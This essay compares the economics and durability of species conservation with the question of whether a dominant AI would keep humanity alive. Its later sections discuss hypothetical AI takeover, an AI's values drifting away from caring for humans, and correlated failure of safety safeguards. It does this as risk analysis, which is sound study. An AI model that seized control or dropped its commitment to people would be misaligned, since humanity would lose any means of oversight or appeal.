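The total cost of saving threatened species is small compared with the world's wealth. McCarthy and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, asked experts on 211 threatened bird species how much it would cost to move each species down one category of extinction risk within ten years, and how much people were already spending on it. They used the answers to estimate costs for all 1,115 threatened bird species in their study, then for other kinds of organisms.

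The median bird species in a sample of 211 needed about $848,000 a year, or roughly 11 billionths of world output, which was then around $75 trillion. That share is comparable to the tiny shares in Christiano's argument. But the median species received $65,000, just under one billionth of world output, and only seven species had at least 90 percent of the money they needed.

One reader defended Bernard Arnault's refusal to give away $77 by saying that too many people could ask. That excuse is weak for threatened species, because the total cost of protecting them is small. McCarthy and colleagues estimate that lowering the extinction risk of all known threatened species would cost $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, or about 0.006 percent of world output. This would not cover full recovery, and the estimate is rough for anything other than birds, because they scaled up from birds using data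 from New Zealand.

Protecting the most important places would cost much more. McCarthy and colleagues estimate $76.1 billion a year for key sites on land, and $78.1 billion for sites and species combined, counting shared costs once. That was only about 0.1 percent of world output, and less than a fifth of what consumers spent on soft drinks. But it is about a million times the one-billionth share that Christiano considers, so people's failure to pay it does not refute the argument about very small costs.

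Managing all the bird sites properly would cost about $14 billion a year. The other $51 billion of the total would go to buying land or compensating its owners, based on what the land could earn from farming. More than three-quarters of the total is therefore opportunity cost, which landowners and farmers would bear if nobody compensated them.

Newer estimates are higher, mainly because they cover more. Altiorem's *Financing nature*, a summary of a report on conservation funding, gives the cost of halting biodiversity loss altogether. The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *State of Finance for Nature 2026* covers "nature-based solutions", which include sustainable farming and some pollution control. The amount UNEP considers necessary equals half a percent of world output, according to IISD's *UNEP report calls for increase in NbS investment to meet global goals*.

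| Source | Spent per year | Needed per year | Need as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, species and key sites | no total given | $78 billion | 0.1% |
| Altiorem, all biodiversity | $124–143 billion (2019) | $722–967 billion | 0.7–1.0% |
| UNEP, nature-based solutions | $220 billion (2023) | $571 billion by 2030 | 0.5% |

Some of this spending is growing quickly. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025) shows biodiversity-related funding from developed to developing countries rising from $13 billion in 2019 to $29.8 billion in 2023. The part specifically for biodiversity rose from $7.6 billion to $16.8 billion. Governments had promised at least $20 billion by 2025, so whether they were on course depends on which measure is used.

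Even so, the total falls well short of what governments have agreed is necessary. At a UN conference in Yerevan in October 2026, they reviewed their 23 targets for 2030. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the world is off track to meet them. Governments agreed to speed up, but AsiaOne's *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action* (2026) describes the funding as still elusive.

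### Which species get the money

People spend this money unevenly, which averages don't show. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman studied what American governments spent on individual listed species around 1990. About half of the money went to ten species, including the bald eagle, the grizzly bear and the Florida panther. Larger animals received more than smaller ones, and mammals and birds received more than reptiles and amphibians. Other things being equal, species in greater danger received less.

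Leah Gerber (2016), in *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery*, compared spending on 1,125 species with the government's recovery plans for them. Carrying out the plans would have cost $1.21 billion a year, less than $4 per American, and the government provided under a quarter of it. Some species received more than their plans recommended but kept declining. Gerber calculated that redirecting their surplus could fully fund more than 180 others.

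Appeal explains only part of the pattern. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion spent each year on listed species went to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast. Most people find steelhead less appealing than pandas, but these fish support commercial fisheries, and several tribes have treaty rights to catch them. At the low end, the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020.

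The imbalance is similar worldwide. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard et al., 2025) reviewed about 14,600 conservation projects from a 25-year period. Vertebrates received 83 percent of the money, and about 29 percent went to species not in danger. Only around 6 percent of threatened species received any support from these projects.

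A wealthy society may therefore be generous to species on average and still be willing to spend almost nothing on a particular snail. In the rule *v* > *c*, the relevant *v* is what the society would give up for that snail, which can be close to zero even in a country that spends hundreds of millions of dollars protecting fish.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat weighing three or four grams, lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common in the 1980s, but surveys from the mid-1990s on found it in fewer and fewer places. Australia listed it as endangered in 2001 and adopted a recovery plan in 2004.

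In January 2009 researchers estimated that about 20 bats were left and urged the government to start breeding them in captivity. The government asked a group of experts for advice, and the environment minister, Peter Garrett, approved a rescue in July. When the rescue team arrived in August, it found only one bat and failed to catch it. The team last recorded the bat's call on August 26.

A captive colony of the bats would have cost Australia almost nothing by the standards of national spending. The government had recently spent about A$400 million on an immigration detention center on the island where they lived. No industry stood to lose from the rescue either. Nobody had established what was killing the bats, so there was no mine or trade to shut down, and a national park already covered most of the island.

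In *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings to the recent extinctions of three Australian vertebrate species* (2017), John Woinarski and colleagues concluded that the loss was predictable and probably preventable. Australian law made nobody explicitly responsible for preventing an extinction. Money was especially scarce for species with little public appeal, and the recovery plan had no procedure for an emergency. Another of the three species, the Christmas Island forest skink, was added to Australia's list of threatened species in January 2014, four months before the last known skink died in captivity.

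Garrett might have lost the bat even with a quicker decision, because nobody had ever bred the species in captivity. But early action worked better for two of the island's reptiles. Staff began collecting blue-tailed skinks and Lister's geckos in 2009, while they could still find a few dozen of each. Both species have since disappeared from the wild on the island, but the captive populations grew to more than a thousand each.

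### The vaquita

The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in Mexico's Upper Gulf of California, has had far more attention than the bat did. Its numbers fell from nearly 600 in 1997 to about ten, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026). It drowns in gillnets, long walls of mesh that fishermen set for shrimp and for totoaba, a large endangered fish whose swim bladder sells for very high prices in Asia.

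In 2015 Mexico banned most gillnets in the vaquita's range for two years and set aside about $70 million, around 0.006 percent of the country's annual output, to compensate the fishing communities. Yet the vaquita population fell from roughly 60 to 30 in the following year. Compensation went mainly to people who held permits or owned boats, so many crew members received little. The payments also could not match the income from illegal totoaba fishing, in which one night's catch could be worth more than months of legal fishing.

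A last attempt to protect the vaquita in captivity failed in 2017, when a female died soon after her capture. In 2020 Mexico adopted stricter fishing rules but never fully put them into effect. Enforcement has worked better in a small core zone, where the navy sank concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets.

In October 2026, the Mexican government cut the area closed to gillnets by 86 percent, from about 11,000 square kilometers to 1,562. Reuters' *Mexico shrinks protected area as world’s rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum wanted to protect biodiversity while letting fishermen make a better living. The new rules also shorten the nightly fishing ban by three hours and open a shipping corridor through the core zone. Compulsory satellite tracking of boats will not start for another year.

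Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs the international committee on the vaquita's recovery, makes a serious argument for a smaller zone. He argues that patrols are more effective when concentrated where the animals live than when spread over thousands of empty kilometers (Aristegui Noticias, *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina*, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity replies that scientists have repeatedly seen vaquitas outside the area where Mexico enforces the ban. Outsiders may find it hard to judge who is right because Mexico's fisheries agency has sealed its information on the vaquita for 12 years, according to Méndez (*Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar*, 2026).

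The bat and the porpoise were both cheap to protect relative to national wealth, but the obstacles were different. On Christmas Island, officials faced no opposition but took too long to act. In Mexico, the danger was well known and the government paid, but the fishing crews who had to give up their nets still had strong reasons to keep using them. More money might have helped there if it had reached the crews and come with reliable enforcement.

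### Condors and salmon

People sometimes go to great lengths to save a species. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left, and biologists decided to bring them all into captivity. The National Audubon Society sued to keep some in the wild, but the biologists caught the last wild condor in 1987. Zoos bred the birds and began releasing them in 1992, and there are now more than 500, most of them in the wild.

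The condor rescue has cost more than $5 million a year for much of its history, and it has no end date. Condors eat carcasses that contain fragments of lead bullets, so staff regularly catch the birds, test their blood and treat them for poisoning. California phased out lead ammunition for all hunting by 2019, which passed a small part of the cost on to hunters. Taxpayers, donors and zoos have paid most of the rest, and no single industry has had to shut down. $5 million is less than a millionth of the United States' annual output. The rescue therefore shows that people will persist with a difficult task for decades, but not that they would do so if it were expensive.

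Salmon in the Columbia River basin come closer to one. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams there, counts more than $17 billion in costs for fish and wildlife since the early 1980s. The total includes the value of electricity it could not generate because it sent water past the turbines to help young fish. Millions of electricity customers share the cost. Tribes with treaty rights, fishing businesses and environmental groups have repeatedly gone to court to keep the effort going.

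These payments have had disappointing results. William Jaeger and Mark Scheuerell (2023), in *Return(s) on investment*, found no evidence that four decades of restoration had increased the number of wild salmon and steelhead in the basin. Many biologists think that removing four dams on the lower Snake River would help more. The dams are still in place, even though by some estimates removing them would cost less than the agency has already spent. Much of the loss would fall on nearby grain shippers and irrigators.

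### Whether richer countries protect more

If cost as a share of wealth decided whether nature was protected, richer countries should protect it better, because protecting the same bat or forest would take a smaller part of their income. The evidence for this is mixed. Joppa and Pfaff found no sign that a country's income affected how strongly its reserves were biased toward remote land. Beacham found no significant link between income per person and the protection of ecoregions.

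The figures from McCarthy and colleagues make it possible to compare how much of the estimated need each group of countries was meeting:

| Income group | Threatened birds | Management of key sites already protected |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 47% |
| Upper-middle | 5% | 63% |
| Lower-middle | 17% | 33% |
| Low | 15% | 25% |

Wealth seems to help countries run parks, which need rangers and vehicles every year. It makes little difference for threatened birds, for which the richest and poorest countries met about the same share of the need. Foreign aid probably raises the figures for poor countries, so the table does not show what each group would do with only its own money.

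Other comparisons favor some poor countries. *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (Peter Lindsey and colleagues, 2017) ranks countries by how much room they leave for large wild animals, how much of those animals' range they protect, and what share of their income they spend on conservation. The top five were Botswana, Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe, partly because they still have large animals, which also attract tourists, while much of Europe lost its own long ago. *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance* (Tatsuya Amano and colleagues, 2018) covers 461 species and finds that the quality of government was a better predictor of how they fared than economic growth was.

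Hard times do weaken support. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether the environment or economic growth should have priority. In 2009, during a severe recession, 51 percent chose growth and 42 percent chose the environment, the first time growth had led since Gallup began asking in 1984. By 2019, after a long recovery, 65 percent chose the environment and 30 percent chose growth. The question doesn't mention endangered species, and many respondents were probably thinking of pollution or climate change. Still, the results suggest that *v* rises and falls with how secure people feel, and can fall even when a country remains very rich by historical standards.

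### Cost to the whole or cost to a few

Harmful subsidies show unusually clearly the difference between the total cost of protection and who bears it. UNEP counts $2.4 trillion in public subsidies that damaged nature in 2023, mostly for fossil fuels, farming and water use. That is more than ten times what the world spent on nature-based solutions. Cutting such a subsidy can protect nature while saving the government money. Governments promised in 2022 to cut or reform at least $500 billion a year of this support by 2030, but four years later the Yerevan conference still listed subsidy reform among the priorities for faster action.

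Subsidies persist partly because removing them hurts the people who receive them. A farmer would notice the loss of cheap water at once, while each taxpayer would gain only a little and the benefit to wildlife downstream would win no votes. Some recipients are also poor, and a sudden rise in fuel prices can seriously harm them. But compensating them would usually cost less than the subsidy, so the country as a whole could still gain.

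Beacham's results also suggest that politics matters. Protection of ecoregions grew as more environmental groups became active in a country and as its government joined more environmental treaties. Each effect was about as large as that of the land's suitability for crops. The result for environmental groups weakened in some checks, and countries where people already care about nature may attract more of these groups. National income had no clear effect, although it would matter most if protection depended on what a country could afford.

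Who bears the cost therefore seems to predict whether people keep a protection better than cost as a share of wealth does, though no study has directly compared the two for the same set of species. Such a study would need to record the total cost of protecting each species and the largest loss to any one group, and to include species that nobody tried to protect. Both measures would have wrongly predicted that the pipistrelle would survive, because its rescue was cheap for Australia and threatened nobody's income.

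## What carries over to an AI that could keep humans alive

The Christmas Island pipistrelle went extinct even though the government had agreed to save it, could easily afford to, and faced no opposition. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might do better, because it could act faster than a government department and because people, unlike bats, can ask for help. But any weaker party that depends on a stronger one would face some of the difficulties in the conservation record, most obviously that the protection has to last.

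### A promise that must hold every year

A reserve has to survive every year's budget, election and copper price. The simplest model of this risk is a constant hazard rate, meaning that a reserve that has survived so far has the same chance of failing each year. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI systems working through long tasks and compares it to radioactive decay, which is usually described by a half-life.

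Amazonia provides numbers for an illustration. Golden Kroner and colleagues found rollbacks in 245 of the region's state-designated protected areas, or 12 percent, between 1961 and 2017. Many of those areas did not exist for the whole period, so suppose that the 12 percent built up over 30 years. The 30 years is an assumption, and the calculation is not one that Golden Kroner and colleagues make. If *h* is the yearly chance of a rollback, then

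(1 − *h*)³⁰ = 0.88, so *h* ≈ 0.0043

or about 0.43 percent. At that rate 65 percent of the reserves would be untouched after a century, and 1.4 percent after a thousand years. The half-life is about 163 years.

A thousand years is a reasonable period to consider. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) classifies the ways humanity might survive into the far future despite AI. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering whether an AI's goals could go wrong at any point over thousands of years.

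As a forecast for Amazonian parks, let alone for humanity, the calculation is much too crude. For one thing, a rollback is not an extinction. Of the 440 rollbacks in Amazonia, 322 only loosened the rules and 32 abolished a reserve. If those 32 were all different places, governments abolished about 1.6 percent of the region's reserves. De Vos, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of proclaimed privately protected areas in South Africa*, found similarly low figures. Between 1926 and 2018, 2.2 percent of South Africa's state-owned nature reserves and 6.2 percent of its private ones lost their legal status. Applying the same formula to each figure gives very different results:

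| Event and assumed rate | Chance per year | Unaffected after 100 years | Unaffected after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollback, Amazonia (12% in 30 years) | 0.43% | 65% | 1.4% |
| Abolition, Amazonia (1.6% in 30 years) | 0.05% | 95% | 58% |
| Abolition, private reserves in South Africa (6.2% in 92 years) | 0.07% | 93% | 50% |
| Abolition, state reserves in South Africa (2.2% in 92 years) | 0.02% | 98% | 79% |

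The South African rates are somewhat too low, since many of the reserves are much younger than 92 years. Even so, the share of reserves that would stay protected for a thousand years ranges from almost nothing to about four-fifths, depending on what counts as a failure. Governments later reversed two-thirds of the Amazonian rollbacks. If those reversals were spread evenly over the reserves and repaired all the damage, only 4 percent of reserves would have permanently lost protection in 30 years, and 26 percent would avoid permanent loss for a thousand years.

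The risk also differs greatly from place to place. Suriname and Guyana had no rollbacks, while Colombia's affected most of its reserves. Suppose that half of all reserves are perfectly safe and the other half lose 24 percent of their number every 30 years. The average loss in the first 30 years is still 12 percent, but half of the reserves now last a thousand years, because the safe ones never fail. A reserve of unknown type would have a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, and surviving the first 30 years would raise the probability that it was one of the safe ones only from 50 to 57 percent.

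The hazard may not stay constant either. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out what it would take for anything, from a species to a computer file, to last forever. The chance is zero with any fixed yearly risk, so the risk has to keep shrinking, and quickly enough. In one version of the model, the subject survives the first year with probability *p*, the second with probability *p*ᵇ, the third with *p* to the power *b*², and so on, where *b* is less than 1. The chance of surviving forever is then *p* to the power 1/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.99, the risk falls by about 1 percent a year, and the chance of surviving forever equals the chance of surviving 100 years at the starting risk. A reserve that began with the Amazonian rate of 0.43 percent and followed this decline would have a 65 percent chance of lasting forever.

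But risks can also grow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which AI speeds up economic growth, and the yearly chance of human extinction rises steadily as consumption grows. In Amazonia, the rate of rollbacks has risen since the 1960s. Long-run survival therefore depends less on the risk in a typical year than on whether the risk fades over time, which for an AI depends on whether its aims would become stable.

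### What people have that wildlife lacks

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that if AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unwanted changes in their own values and those of their descendants, even a minimal concern for humanity could last indefinitely. Governments lack this stability. Presidents redrew the boundaries of Bears Ears in 2017, 2021 and 2026, each time after the White House had changed hands, whereas an AI would not have to win elections to stay in power.

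An AI's commitment to keeping humans alive might not be stable. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, thinks it likely, and perhaps desirable, that a superintelligent AI's moral code will keep developing, and that it might end up very far from where it started. Eubanks also sees a special problem for any single intelligent system that can modify itself, and links it to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Even stable aims would protect humanity only if they included its survival. If an AI's aims settled with no place for humanity, there would be no change of government that might restore one.

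Keeping humanity alive might also take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Nesov gives a way to estimate part of that share, the loss from delaying expansion into space to spare humanity. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and because the universe is expanding, every few years of delay would put roughly one more out of reach. A year's delay would therefore lose an AI about one ten-billionth of what it could have had, which is within the range Christiano guessed. Yet people have left most threatened bird species short of money even when the sums needed were only a few billionths of world output, and Nesov admits in the comments that the small size of the sacrifice "only helps up to a point". Nesov still puts the chance of human extinction at 20 percent.

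The clearest advantage humans have over protected species is speech, because an AI could offer to trade with people. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants would make good trading partners if anyone could talk to them, in reply to the common claim that an advanced AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, it could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner, and it could also clear pipes or inspect the inside of walls. People can't take these services by force, and they go without them because they have no way to make the offer or hold the ants to a deal.

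Grace adds that even a creature with no useful skills can be worth bargaining with if it can agree to move out of the way. Much of the expense of protecting wildlife arises because animals can't make such agreements. If wolves could promise to leave sheep alone in return for a supply of deer, European governments would not have had their main reason for weakening the wolf's protection. If Rice's whales could understand warnings about ship traffic and keep clear, protecting them would be far less trouble for the oil industry.

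Unlike the pipistrelle, people could also report that they were in danger and explain why. That would reduce the risk of dying out through neglect or ignorance, but it might do little against an agent that already understood the danger and had other priorities. Vaquitas kept dying even though everyone involved knew what was killing them. Bargaining works only while people have something to offer. Grace expects that AI systems will eventually be able to do everything people do, and suggests that they might find uses for ants for longer than they find uses for people.

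Van Belle proposes some reasons for sparing humanity that hardly arise with wildlife. One is "recurprocity", a mixture of recursion and reciprocity. An AI might treat humans well in the hope that its more powerful successors would treat it well in turn. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly suggests that an AI might keep humans alive to show aliens, or later versions of itself, that it can be trusted. Van Belle also suggests that an AI might keep humans as insurance, because without a biological body it might be unable to reproduce some human experiences and would not want to lose them for good.

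Van Belle has high confidence in both but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any of the principles. An AI that treats humans well gains nothing from a successor that doesn't know or care how it treated them. The insurance is worth keeping only until the AI has learned what it wanted to know, or has stored enough to recreate it. Van Belle is equally confident in an opposing principle, that an AI would put its own needs above those of humans.

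### What wildlife has that people might lack

Wild animals can't argue for their own protection, but some of the people who hold power over them do it for them. Keles and colleagues include this in their model of how Brazil shrinks its reserves, which treats each decision as a bargain between two government agencies. The development agency wants to cut every reserve that prevents someone from making a profit, and the environment agency wants to keep every reserve that prevents damage. Both have more at stake where the land is more profitable, because the forest there is also the most likely to disappear without protection. If either agency could decide alone, it would get its way everywhere.

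In Brazil, reserves near cities were at higher risk of losing protection, which suggests that the development side had influence. Reserves that had already lost much of their forest were also at higher risk, which suggests that the conservation side did too. A single AI with a conservation ethic would weigh both considerations itself. It might weigh them more fairly than Brazil does, but nobody would have the job of resisting when it decided against the forest, or against humanity.

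American wildlife depends heavily on such resistance. E&E News (2023) identified 53 final decisions by the Fish and Wildlife Service under the Endangered Species Act between January 2022 and the start of May 2023, including listings and maps of critical habitat. At least 38 concerned species that had been the subject of lawsuits. The Act would probably protect far fewer animals if the agency could act at its own pace and nobody could sue it.

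People could plead their own case, but a ruling in their favor would protect them only if the AI obeyed it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. If there were many AIs of roughly equal strength, some might play the role that conservation groups and courts play now, which is much of what Hanson and Grace hope for. If there were only one, people could appeal its decisions only to the AI itself. The spotted owl's forests stayed protected partly because several institutions had to agree to end the protection, whereas a single AI could stop protecting humans without anyone else's agreement.

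Humanity is also a single species. Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive for a very long time. Living things in general do it by existing in many independent copies, so that some can fail without ending the whole. A subject that exists only once has to foresee and avoid every fatal danger. Keeping many copies can work surprisingly well even when each copy is unreliable. Suppose someone stores data on a drive that has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, adds another drive in a separate place every year, and replaces any that fail. The data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a fixed yearly chance, however small, of something destroying all the drives together, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

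People who settled on several planets would be safer from an asteroid, but no safer if an AI that ruled all of those planets decided to stop keeping them alive. Having several settlements helps only if they can fail independently, and these would all depend on the same decision.

The survival of 99 percent of listed species does not guarantee the survival of any particular one. An AI could likewise preserve nearly all life on Earth and still fail to preserve humanity. Humanity might even be one of the species more likely to be lost. Soares argues that people could build a rival superintelligence. If so, they resemble the wolf, whose protection weakened because of the damage it does, more than the panda, which threatens nobody.

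The loss would also be final. The high rate of reversals in Amazonia is reassuring about legal protections, but it carries over to humanity only for harms that leave people alive to benefit from a reversal.

### Whether human conservation is evidence about AI

The comparisons so far assume that people's treatment of wildlife is relevant to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describe the human wish to preserve nature as a "weird contingent drive" and call basing hopes about AI on it "a kind of wishful thinking". People evolved among animals, take pleasure in them, and need forests for water and timber. They also live in societies with courts, voters and campaign groups. An AI may have none of these motives or constraints. If the objection succeeds, neither the rescue of the California condor nor the collapse of the vaquita is evidence about whether an AI would save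 humanity.

One reply is that human conduct might influence what AI becomes. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) predicts that how humanity lives alongside nature will help determine how a superintelligence sees and treats people. Van Belle similarly suggests that if aliens were due to arrive in 2040 and had already intercepted every human broadcast, people might want to start behaving better. Nesov's version is more concrete, since today's language models do learn from human writing.

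That reply leaves open which lesson an AI would learn. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader objected that humanity has a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species it didn't care about, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do any better. Another answered that people put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive. Both describe the record fairly. People also write about nature more generously than they spend on it, and a model trained on text might learn the more generous attitude. Nobody has shown how much any of this would influence a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that its desires would end up strange whatever people had taught it.

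The record is relevant even if AIs do not resemble people. Some versions of the hope that an AI would keep humans alive rest on the general claim that a powerful agent with a conservation ethic will keep weaker species alive. The pipistrelle is a clear counterexample, so such an ethic is not enough by itself to guarantee survival, whether the agent is human or an AI.

A defender of the hope could argue that an ethic might be enough if the agent is also quick, attentive and well informed, and has already secured its position. In the Australian case, the government was slow and nobody knew what was killing the bats. The human record can't refute this narrower claim, because no human government has ever met all the conditions. But the narrower claim also needs more support than the original, because someone has to show that a future AI would meet those conditions.

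Researchers can't use this record to estimate the probability that a dominant AI would keep humans alive. The thousands of rollbacks are a large sample of decisions about places, but they all come from one kind of dominant agent, humanity. Estimating how often dominant agents in general preserve weaker kinds would require many different agents. Even for humans, the sample is smaller than it looks, because most rollbacks came from legal acts that changed many reserves at once. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies a standard distinction from economics to estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, separating risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody knows them. The lifetime of an Amazonian park is fairly close to a case of risk, but an AI's treatment of people is a case of uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.43 percent to it.

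### How reliable the ethic would have to be

Even without knowing how often an AI's ethic would fail, it is possible to work out how rarely it could be allowed to. The constant-hazard model gives the highest acceptable yearly chance of failure, if a single failure means extinction and nothing else would prevent it:

| Desired chance of survival | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,400 |
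| 90% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The Amazonian rollback rate is about 1 in 235 a year. State-owned reserves in South Africa, the most durable group in the earlier comparison, lose their status at a rate of roughly 1 in 4,000 a year. Even at that rate, protection would have less than a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Showing that an ethic was reliable enough would be harder than stating the required rate. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000, an observer would need about 300,000 trouble-free years, three times as many as the rate implies. Engineers can collect experience quickly by running many machines at once, but good behavior by AIs that people can still switch off would be limited evidence of how a dominant AI would behave. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*,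 warn that some safety techniques may work up to a certain level of AI capability and fail beyond it.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people would gain and what else they could do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who cares about human welfare accepts only rather small long-run risks of extinction under some assumptions, but much larger ones if extra consumption loses its value more slowly. Taking a large risk can also be sensible when the alternative is worse. Nesov doubts that humanity is in that position, because nearly all the other threats to its existence over the next thousand years are of its own making, and a world able to agree on a pause in AI development could probably manage those as well.

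*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) recommends that decision-makers start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what would prevent it. Under this approach, anyone who proposes relying on an AI's goodwill must give reasons to expect that goodwill to last. While people still have a choice, it seems unreasonable to make an AI's ethics their only safeguard, because nobody could show that those ethics met even the less demanding figures in the table. If an AI had already taken control, people might have nothing else to rely on.

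An ethic that is one safeguard among several has to meet a much lower standard. Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 percent, which is worse than with the single technique. They also examined seven ways of making AI safe against seven general causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques have the same weaknesses.

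Suppose that an AI's ethic failed once in a thousand years on average, and that other safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 such failures. The risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which would give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. But if whatever corrupted the ethic also disabled the other safeguards half the time, the risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year, and the chance of survival would fall to about 61 percent.

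The snail darter seemed to have three layers of protection: a strict statute, a Supreme Court judgment and a unanimous refusal by the Endangered Species Committee. All three depended on Congress leaving the law alone, so one paragraph in a spending bill was enough to remove them. High cost is a common reason for safeguards to fail together. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean whatever developers give up to make an AI safe, usually some of its performance, and note that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. Opportunity cost has the same effect in conservation, where a valuable mine can weaken a government's goodwill and its willingness to keep the law at the same time.

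Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it fails more often. By that reasoning, a fairly unreliable ethic could still be worth having. If one AI became stronger than all the others combined, law and trade among them would protect people much less, and an ethic might be the only protection left. If instead one AI stopped caring about humanity, others that still cared might restrain it. But if the same company had trained them all the same way, they might all stop caring for the same reason, and having many of them would add little protection.
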